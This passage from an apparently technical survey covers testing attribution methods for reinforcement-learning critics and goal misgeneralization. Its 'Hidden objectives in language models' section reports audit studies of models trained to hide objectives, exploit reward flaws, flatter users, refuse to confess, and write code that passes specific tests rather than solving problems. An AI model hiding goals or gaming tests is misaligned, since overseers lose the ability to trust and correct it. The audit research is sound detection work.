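Their method uses a sequence model to convert each trajectory into a list of numbers, then groups similar trajectories into clusters. For each cluster, it trains a new agent on the data without that cluster. If leaving out some of the clusters changes the action chosen in the state of interest, the method attributes the decision to the one of those clusters whose removal least changes a summary of all the trajectories in the data set.

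This is leave-one-out retraining with clusters in place of single experiences, so it includes the effects of bootstrapping. It needs only one new agent per cluster, but a cluster may contain many different rewards. It also explains an action instead of a value. Deshmukh and colleagues compared the retrained agents' estimated values for the initial state, which is closer to tracing a critic's output. But each new agent has a new policy, so a lower value may mean the agent behaves worse, predicts less reward for the same behaviour, or both.

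In *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tested four of the original paper's claims. They had partial code for one environment and rebuilt the others. They found partial support for three claims: that training on fewer trajectories lowers the value of the initial state, that trajectories in a cluster share high-level patterns, and that trajectories far from a state can influence the decision there. They could not support the fourth, that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision, because the original experiments were too limited.

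## How can an attribution be tested when the true reward source is known?

Retraining can check an influence score because it produces the quantity the score estimates. Many other attribution methods have no such quantity to compare against, so researchers often ask whether the results make sense to a person. Beechey and colleagues, for example, support their Shapley method by noting that its explanations match human intuition.

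This is weak evidence, because an explanation can look right without depending on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps of an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses neither the classifier nor its training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps.

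A correct explanation can also look wrong. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the reward for a single step in games whose reward code they knew. In one grid, the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which it then covers. Gradient maps suggested that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if not. Tests on hand-made frames supported this, as the output was close to 1 when there was no goal block anywhere and close to 0 when there were two, even if the agent had reached one of them. In ordinary play the two rules gave nearly the same outputs, so an analyst relying on common sense would probably have chosen the wrong one.

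### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of saliency maps that don't depend on how the maps look. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compares the new maps with the originals. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of them. That network has only memorized the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

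They applied the first test to Inception v3, a large image classifier, and both tests to smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when layers were given random weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized.

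The outline of a bird remained visible in integrated gradients maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs changed so much that the rank correlation with the original signed map fell to about zero. The outline survives because, with a baseline of zero, the method multiplies each input by an average gradient, so an input of zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are.

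The CoinRun attributions are also zero wherever the hidden channel's activation is zero. A bright patch on a coin may therefore show only that the channel responds to coins. The size and sign of the attribution depend on the later layers that compute the value.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified is sensitive to random weights, but that the results also depend on the randomization method.

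For a critic, the test with shuffled labels would use shuffled rewards instead. Failing either test is a good reason to reject a method, but passing is only weak evidence that the method works. A gradient map depends on the critic's weights, but it still can't distinguish a gem from a signpost that points to it.

### Benchmarking saliency maps on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five perturbation methods on deep Q-networks for four games, using 1,000 states per game. Most of the methods passed the random-weights test, but the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed too little when the output layer had random weights. Huber and colleagues traced this to the formula, which adds up the changes in all the action scores. Using only the chosen action's score made the maps much more sensitive.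 A critic has only one output, so this fault should not affect its maps.

A second test measured whether the pixels that a map marks as important affect the output. It starts with a fully hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those marked most important. If the map is right, the output should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues measured the chosen action's Q-value, which represented the value of the state, and its advantage separately. They hid pixels with either black or random noise.

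The table gives the Q-value scores for two of the games, on a scale where the Q-value of the full frame is 1. Occlusion sensitivity covers the frame with black squares, and RISE averages the effects of many random masks:

| Map | Pac-Man, black | Pac-Man, noise | Frostbite, black | Frostbite, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion sensitivity | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
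| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Every method beat a random map when the test hid pixels with black, but only RISE did when it used noise, and only slightly. When Huber and colleagues made the occluding squares grey, the scores rose to 2.98 and 3.54 with noise but fell to about the level of a random map with black. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether the map and the test hide pixels in a similar way.

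Scores well above 1 are also a warning sign. They suggest that many partly hidden frames had a higher Q-value than the full frame, so a map can score well by producing unnatural images whose value the network overestimates.

SARFA did best for the advantage with black pixels in three of the four games. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at marked the displayed score, although the other methods' maps regularly did. The score is a good indicator of a state's value, but displaying it doesn't earn the agent any reward. A map could therefore do well on this benchmark by finding a cue that is not a source of reward.

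### A proposed test with planted rewards

A planted reward is one that the experimenter puts at a chosen place and time, with a chosen size, so the correct attribution is known. The design that follows is a proposal, not a published experiment.

The simulator generates many small mazes, each with an apple worth 4, a gem worth 10, and two decoys that give no reward. A lamp stands beside the gem in every training maze, and a shell stands beside the apple in 90% of them. The distances to the two prizes, and the agent's chances of reaching them, vary independently, because otherwise the apple's and gem's shares of the value might rise and fall together, and a method could get both right just by following the total value.

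The experiment then has four steps:

1. Fix a policy and record its episodes, so that later changes to the rewards can't change the agent's behaviour.
2. Train a critic on the total reward at each step, without labels for the type of reward.
3. For each test state, use the simulator to calculate the expected discounted number of times the agent will collect each prize, and multiply by the prize's worth. This gives the true expected-reward shares.
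4. Give each attribution method the critic, but not the true shares, and ask it to divide the value among the four objects.

The third step is necessary because the size of a reward is a poor guide to its share of the value. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a Pac-Man agent that got 1 for a normal pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost. The agent still focused on normal pills because the maze contained so many. The researchers had to watch the agents' Q-values and actions over several games to establish what the agents preferred.

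In a large environment, the experimenter could estimate the shares by training a second critic with one output per reward, as in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

The decoys also need their own reference answer. Michaud and colleagues found a natural decoy in Seaquest, where their reward network relied on the score display because it changes when the reward arrives. Removing the display made the network's predictions much noisier. In Breakout, the display changes one step after the reward, and removing it made no difference.

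A critic might use the lamp to predict the gem, in which case a saliency map that marks the lamp would be correct, as with the signpost. To measure this dependence, the experimenter can redraw the test frames in the simulator with the lamp or the gem removed and record how the critic's output changes.

### Retraining without one reward

To find the training sources, the experimenter then sets the gem's reward to 0 throughout the recorded episodes, changes nothing else, and trains a new critic from the same initial weights. The fall in V(s) is the gem's contribution during training. Repeating the comparison with other initial weights shows how much of the fall is noise. With a deep critic, the falls for the apple and the gem may not add up to the original value, so the experimenter should report both.

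If the training data are representative and nothing has changed since, this fall should be close to the gem's expected-reward share. The test therefore needs conditions in which the two differ. The earlier examples with S and J, using a table critic, provide two:

| Condition | V(S) | Gem's expected-reward share | Fall in V(S) without the gem's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative training data | 5.22 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
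| Gem room closed after training | 5.22 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Five apples and five gems in the training data | 6.30 | 2.70 | 4.50 |

A method that gives the gem 2.70 in the second row has identified a source of reward in training, while one that gives it 0 counts only the reward still ahead. Either result can be correct if the method's designers said beforehand which quantity it estimates.

### Scores to report

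Suppose a method divides the value of S as follows:

| Object | True share | Method's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2.52 | 3.00 | +0.48 |
| Gem | 2.70 | 1.20 | −1.50 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1.02 | +1.02 |
| Total | 5.22 | 5.22 | 0 |

The method misattributes 1.50 of the value, or 29% of the total. It falsely credits 1.02, or 20%, to decoys. Any residual should be reported on a separate line.

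The third score is rank correlation, which compares the test states' ranking by true share with their ranking by the method's answer, separately for each prize. Shares tend to be larger in states with higher values, so even a method that just returns V(s) can have a positive correlation. The experimenter should therefore also calculate the correlation among states with nearly equal values.

Rank correlation is the only one of these scores that suits a squared saliency map, because the map's values are not in units of reward. Shapley values measure differences from a baseline, so their errors are meaningful only if the true shares are also measured as differences from that baseline.

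The experimenter should train several critics for each condition and average the results within each critic. States from the same critic are not independent tests, because the same weights produce all their values.

### Three controls

The first control is a critic trained on shuffled rewards, with each recorded reward moved to a random step. Gems then no longer predict more reward than anything else, so if a method still gives the gem a large share, that share must come from something other than the critic. The second control is an untrained critic with random weights, where the scores should fall to chance.

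Some methods could pass with a trained critic because they model the environment well. The third control is therefore an explainer that has the simulator, the policy and the rewards, but no access to the critic. It can estimate the shares of 2.52 and 2.70 to any desired accuracy by running the policy from S, so it can score perfectly on true shares without using the critic.

The two can be separated by testing critics whose values differ for a known reason while the environment stays the same. One critic learns from representative data, and another from the data with five apples and five gems. The control produces the same attribution for both. A method that uses the critics' values should attribute about 1.80 more to the gem and 0.72 less to the apple for the second critic than for the first.

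A stricter version of the control also uses the critic's output and scales its shares to match. For the second critic, it would multiply every share by 6.30/5.22, which gives the gem 3.26 instead of 4.50. A method that uses only the environment and the total value can't do better than this by scaling. If a method also uses the training log, the control should too, so that access to the critic is the only difference between them.

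### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to run this full test on a critic with a single output. Several studies have given agents different reward functions and asked people to tell the agents apart. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend such questions because the reward function provides a known answer. They note that nobody has an objective way to establish an agent's "true" subgoal.

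Towers and colleagues used this approach in their study of four Ms. Pac-Man agents. Besides the temporal decomposition, the participants saw three other kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Goals identified | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent after a similar frame in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Temporal reward decomposition | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
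| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | – |

Participants rated the video and the description of the next action almost equally, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. These results are another reason not to judge an explanation by how convincing it seems. The most successful explanation showed behaviour rather than values, so it resembles a control without access to the critic.

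*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) trained three Pac-Man agents, one with the standard rewards, in which blue ghosts are worth most; one with rewards for power pills only; and one with a reward of 1 for every step survived. Participants chose up to two objects as the most important to each agent's strategy, but did not divide a value among them. The explanations were frames altered to make the agent choose a different action, but only 46% to 59% of them had the intended effect. As in Towers and colleagues' study, participants' answers depended on their own skill as well as on the explanation.

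*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) comes closer to separating reward sources automatically. It trains a network to divide the total reward in a 5 × 5 grid, which has a reward in each corner, into separate functions. Some runs gave each corner its own function, but one run put all four corners into a single function, and another grouped three and left the fourth alone. These mistakes are easy to see because the four reward sources are known. However, the method learns the division together with new policies, so it doesn't explain the values of a critic that has already been trained.

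A shared platform would make a planted-reward test easier to repeat. *XRL-Bench* (2024) offers one for explainable reinforcement learning, with interchangeable environments, explanation methods and evaluation measures.

### Hidden objectives in language models

Audits of language models also test whether investigators can find something that experimenters planted. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams that did not know the objective found it.

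Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models. They used two training methods to plant 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and two more to train the models not to confess. Another language model, the investigator, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time, and an examination counted as a success if any guess was correct.

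An investigator that could only chat with the target model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, and raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points for models with the stronger training against confession.

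The chat-only investigator serves much the same purpose as an explainer without access to the critic. Most of the internal tools' 46.9% success rate was possible by chatting alone, but without this comparison, the rate could look like evidence of what the tools had found in the activations.

The investigator's success rate, averaged over all tools, also varied with the planting method, from 51.3% of runs for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. A planted-reward test on critics should therefore vary the learning algorithm and network design, because an attribution method that works on one kind of critic may fail on another.

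Finding the right evidence was not always enough to identify the behaviour. One model wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem. In this model, one internal tool picked out features related to programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

These audits only partly apply to a scalar critic. An investigator can question a language model in words but can get only a number for each state from a critic. Naming the right behaviour in one of ten guesses is also easier than dividing a value among the rewards it came from. An auditor who correctly named the gem would still not know whether it accounted for 2.70 of the critic's output or 4.50.

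## Can attribution show that an instrumental value has become intrinsic?

An agent that needs keys to open chests has good reason to value keys, and it may keep valuing them when there is nothing to open. The key's value would then have changed from instrumental, meaning it depends on a further reward, to intrinsic, meaning the agent values the key even if it leads to no reward. To show this change, an analyst needs evidence of both how the value arose and what it depends on now.

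### A testable version of the claim

Suppose a chest pays 10 and a key pays nothing. An agent that holds a key opens a chest on its third step, so with γ = 0.9 its state is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If there is no other source of reward, an accurate critic gives these values:

| | Chest in the room | No chest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has a key | 8.1 | 0 |
| Agent has no key | 0 | 0 |

The key's effect is the top value in each column minus the bottom value. It is 8.1 with a chest and 0 without one. The hypothesis is that the key's effect without a chest was once close to 0 and is now clearly positive, even though the critic has the information that the chest is missing. Naderi and colleagues' test with diamonds and pickaxes had the same four-way design.

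Checking the word "once" requires saved copies of the critic from earlier in training. If every training level had a chest, the critic might have learned from the start to add 8.1 for a key without checking for a chest. The key's value would then never have depended on seeing a chest, so it would not have changed from instrumental to intrinsic.

TD learning routinely produces values that persist after the chest's reward is gone, so persistence, though the most obvious evidence, is not enough to show that a value has become intrinsic. Suppose an engineer sets the chest's reward to 0 and then trains a table critic only on the last step before the chest. The value of that last state falls from 10 to 0, but the value of the state where the agent first holds the key stays at 8.1 until the agent walks the whole route again.

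A residual doesn't identify its cause either. In a room without a chest, the whole 8.1 is residual, but it would also be 8.1 if the critic overestimated every state by that amount. The analyst therefore also needs to measure the residual in the same room without the key. If it is 0, the key is responsible for the excess, but the analyst still doesn't know why.

The analyst can replay the training log with all chest rewards set to 0. If the key's value falls from 8.1 to 0, that value came from chests. This rules out a shaping reward for picking up keys. However, an outdated instrumental value would have the same history as an intrinsic one.

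### Keys and chests

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco et al., 2021) reports the experiment closest to the hypothesis. It used an adapted version of the maze game Heist, in which an agent collects keys and uses up one key to open each chest. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

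In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it headed for the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Koch and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this was partly because keys offered more frequent success than chests and still tracked the reward in training.

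This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The training rewards could hardly have prevented it. With k keys and c chests, an agent can open at most the smaller of k and c. When keys are scarce, each extra key lets the agent open one more chest, so an agent that wants keys for their own sake behaves much like one that wants them to open chests.

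The behaviour doesn't establish the hypothesis. The agent still had a chest to open while it gathered the surplus keys, so it may have treated them as useful for that chest. The researchers also reported no critic outputs for this game. An analyst could test the hypothesis by recording the critic's value, with and without a key, in mazes with no chests.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game to find out how much contrary experience an agent needs. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but a small proportion had 10 keys and 3 chests, so seven of the keys were useless. Agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys.

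One reason is that training may never remove a flaw that barely lowers the average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that fails completely in 1% of mazes loses at most 0.01 from its average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that favour mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. Their strongest version calculated that best return exactly and prevented the problem at every nonzero proportion they tested, down to 0.001%. A version that estimated it from the agent's own past successes did worse than ordinary training in this game, because an agent rarely finds a high return by chance when chests are scarce.

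An agent can therefore encounter useless keys many times in training and still pursue them. But this study, too, measured behaviour rather than the critic's values.

### Moving the coin

Koch and colleagues examined a critic in CoinRun. They trained agents on the ordinary game, where the coin is beside the end wall, and then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting it only when they happened to run into it.

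The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The higher this percentage was, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

A key has instrumental value because it opens a chest, but the end wall only happens to stand beside the coin. A high value for the wall therefore comes from its having appeared next to the reward, and was never instrumental. The experiment is still useful here because it tests whether a critic's value can stay with one object when the reward moves elsewhere.

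### Reading the critic with attribution

The team first tried to answer this with the tools and the published agent from *Understanding RL Vision*. They confirmed that this agent also ignored a moved coin. The coin had a positive attribution to the value in ordinary levels but generally had none in the altered levels.

They then repeated the feature search on frames from the altered levels. The original study had found a single coin feature, but the new search found several features whose strongest examples contained coins, some together with buzzsaws and some with coloured ground. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive. A plot of the value over a single episode was clearer. It showed the value rising far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it met the coin.

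Jacob Hilton, who led the original study, agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but he had several objections to the attribution results.

The first was that CoinRun has two versions. The published agent had trained on the original, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the two speed squares, so the images were less familiar to the network than the team had realized. This could matter especially for the coin, because the coin feature also responded to one of those squares. Hilton pointed out that weights for an agent trained on the Procgen version were available, so the team could have checked.

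He also noted that the team had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to calculate their attributions. A search for the most important features leaves out weak ones, so it might have dropped the coin feature if that feature still contributed to the value, but less than before. The coin would then appear to contribute nothing. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and then calculating their attributions on the altered ones would avoid this.

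Even a real fall in the coin's attribution could have two causes, because the attribution is the product of an activation and an average derivative. Suppose the coin feature has an activation of 2 and an average derivative of 0.5 in an ordinary level, for an attribution of 1. If the attribution falls to 0.2 when the coin moves, the activation may have dropped to 0.4, which would mean that the early layers no longer recognize the coin. Or the derivative may have dropped to 0.1, which would mean that the later layers no longer raise the value estimate much in response to the coin. Hilton expected a mixture of both. An analyst can report the two factors separately, or copy the coin's activations from an ordinary frame into an altered one and see whether the value estimate rises.

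Finally, he said that a feature's strongest examples can all contain coins even if the feature gives coins only a small weight. The "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature in the original study had buzzsaws in all its examples, but it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

### Comparing the critic's outputs

A later version of the paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, takes a simpler approach that avoids most of these problems. The researchers took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

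This comparison needs no labels or choice of features, and the researchers had trained their own agents on games adapted from Procgen. It is much better evidence than the attribution maps that the critic's value is associated with the end of the level and not with the coin. However, an average can hide effects that cancel. If a coin raised the value in half the images and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the averages would match. Drawing each frame with and without the coin and comparing the values would reveal this.

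The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin normally is. If the actor had the same aim as the critic, it should have stopped there or come back, but it walked through the wall in all 114 cases. Koch and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and that neither had learned to go for the coin.

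### Why the critic's value need not be the actor's aim

The actor's behavior can conflict with the critic's values because a trained PPO actor chooses its moves without using the critic. In ordinary levels, "move right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same moves, so training did not require the critic's values beyond the wall to match the actor's behavior there.

More training would have revealed the conflict. Suppose the critic's value is 0.9 at the wall and 0.6 beyond it, and γ is 0.999, as in CoinRun. Stepping through the wall brings no reward, so the TD error is 0.999 × 0.6 − 0.9, or about −0.3. During training, this error would make the agent take that step less often, but the agent no longer computes TD errors once training ends.

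Sharing a network doesn't guarantee agreement either. The actor and critic in these agents shared their convolutional layers and split after them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the actor needs features for choosing actions, the critic needs features for predicting returns, and a shared layer may help one while hurting the other. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, in general, no single representation can be best for both.

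A critic can also assign a high value to a state without affecting the actor's choice. If holding a key adds 8.1 to the value of every available action, the best action stays the same, as with potential-based shaping. A high critic value for holding a key in an empty room therefore doesn't show that the agent will go out of its way to get one, and the critic may not value keys even if the agent collects useless ones. To say that "the agent" values keys, an analyst needs to measure both the critic and the actor, for instance by recording how much the key changes the critic's output and how long a detour the actor will make to get it.

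### Preferences that outlast their reward

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives the most systematic evidence that an agent can keep pursuing something after it is no longer rewarded for it. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, for a reward of 1. They then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object, which gave 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

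To measure preferences, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored every object using three-quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the object chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, agents still favoured the colours and shapes of their first goal, even when the second goal shared neither.

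Their mathematical model suggests why. It treats each stage as raising the value of the current goal to a fixed target T. Every other object's value changes only in so far as the network treats that object as similar to the goal:

Change in the old object's value = [ T − v(new goal) ] × similarity

Here v(new goal) is the new goal's value before the second stage, and similarity is 0 for unrelated objects. If T is 5 and the first stage has raised the red cross's value to 5, training on an unrelated black ring changes that value by (5 − 0) × 0 = 0. The cross's value stays at 5 because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

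That is also why the result is not a case of instrumental value becoming intrinsic. The first object had rewarded the agent directly, and in these runs the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so the agent could not learn that the first object no longer gave reward. Brown and Young also measured choices, not critic outputs, and they trained each agent only once, although the large number of combinations partly makes up for this.

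### Four explanations of the same high value

Suppose an analyst finds that a critic still outputs 8.1 for an agent with a key in a room without a chest. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The critic has not noticed that the chest is missing, perhaps because the chest would normally be off screen.
- The critic distinguishes the two rooms but has never learned what a key is worth without a chest, so it gives a value learned from similar images.
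- The value is out of date. It was right when the critic last learned, and someone has removed the chest since.
- The key counts in itself, and adds to the value whatever the critic detects about chests.

Attribution alone can't decide between them. In each case, removing the key from the image might lower the output from 8.1 to 0, so a method that compares the two images would give the key the full 8.1. To separate the explanations, the analyst has to change something else. These are the results that each explanation predicts for three such tests:

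| Explanation | Run the policy in the environment as it was at the last update | Make the missing chest obvious | Redraw the room in an unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | No chest to open | Key's effect falls | Key's effect stays |
| Similar images | No chest to open | Key's effect stays | Key's effect falls |
| Out of date | Agent opens a chest | Key's effect falls | Key's effect stays |
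| Counts in itself | No chest to open | Key's effect stays | Key's effect stays |

The first test separates an outdated value from the other three explanations, because only an outdated value was ever correct for that state. The second separates a critic that has not detected the missing chest from one that relies on similar images and from one that assigns value to the key itself. This test works only if the critic has learned elsewhere that a missing chest means less reward. The third separates reliance on similar images from value assigned to the key itself. Since an unfamiliar style might change any critic's output, the analyst should redraw the room in that style both with and without the key and compare the critic's outputs.

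The fourth explanation is the hardest to support because it predicts that neither change to the image has any effect, and a critic that had generalized very broadly from its training images could give the same result. Testing more styles, layouts and types of key would help distinguish the two explanations, but past some point they may describe the same calculation. For example, a network that adds 8.1 whenever it detects a key could be described as valuing keys intrinsically or as crudely predicting chests.

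Further training without chests would be a poor fourth test, because it would tend to lower the value under all four explanations. Each time the agent holds a key and gets nothing, the TD error is negative. If the next state has a value of 0 and η is 0.5, the key state's value falls from 8.1 to 4.05 and then to about 2.03. With enough experience, a table critic loses the value wherever it came from. A critic can keep it permanently only if its features don't distinguish rooms with chests from rooms without them, as with the red and blue doors.

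The agent may keep collecting keys in a chestless room even after the critic gives every state there a value of 0. Picking up a key then has a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing trains the actor to stop, apart from any bonus for varying its actions.
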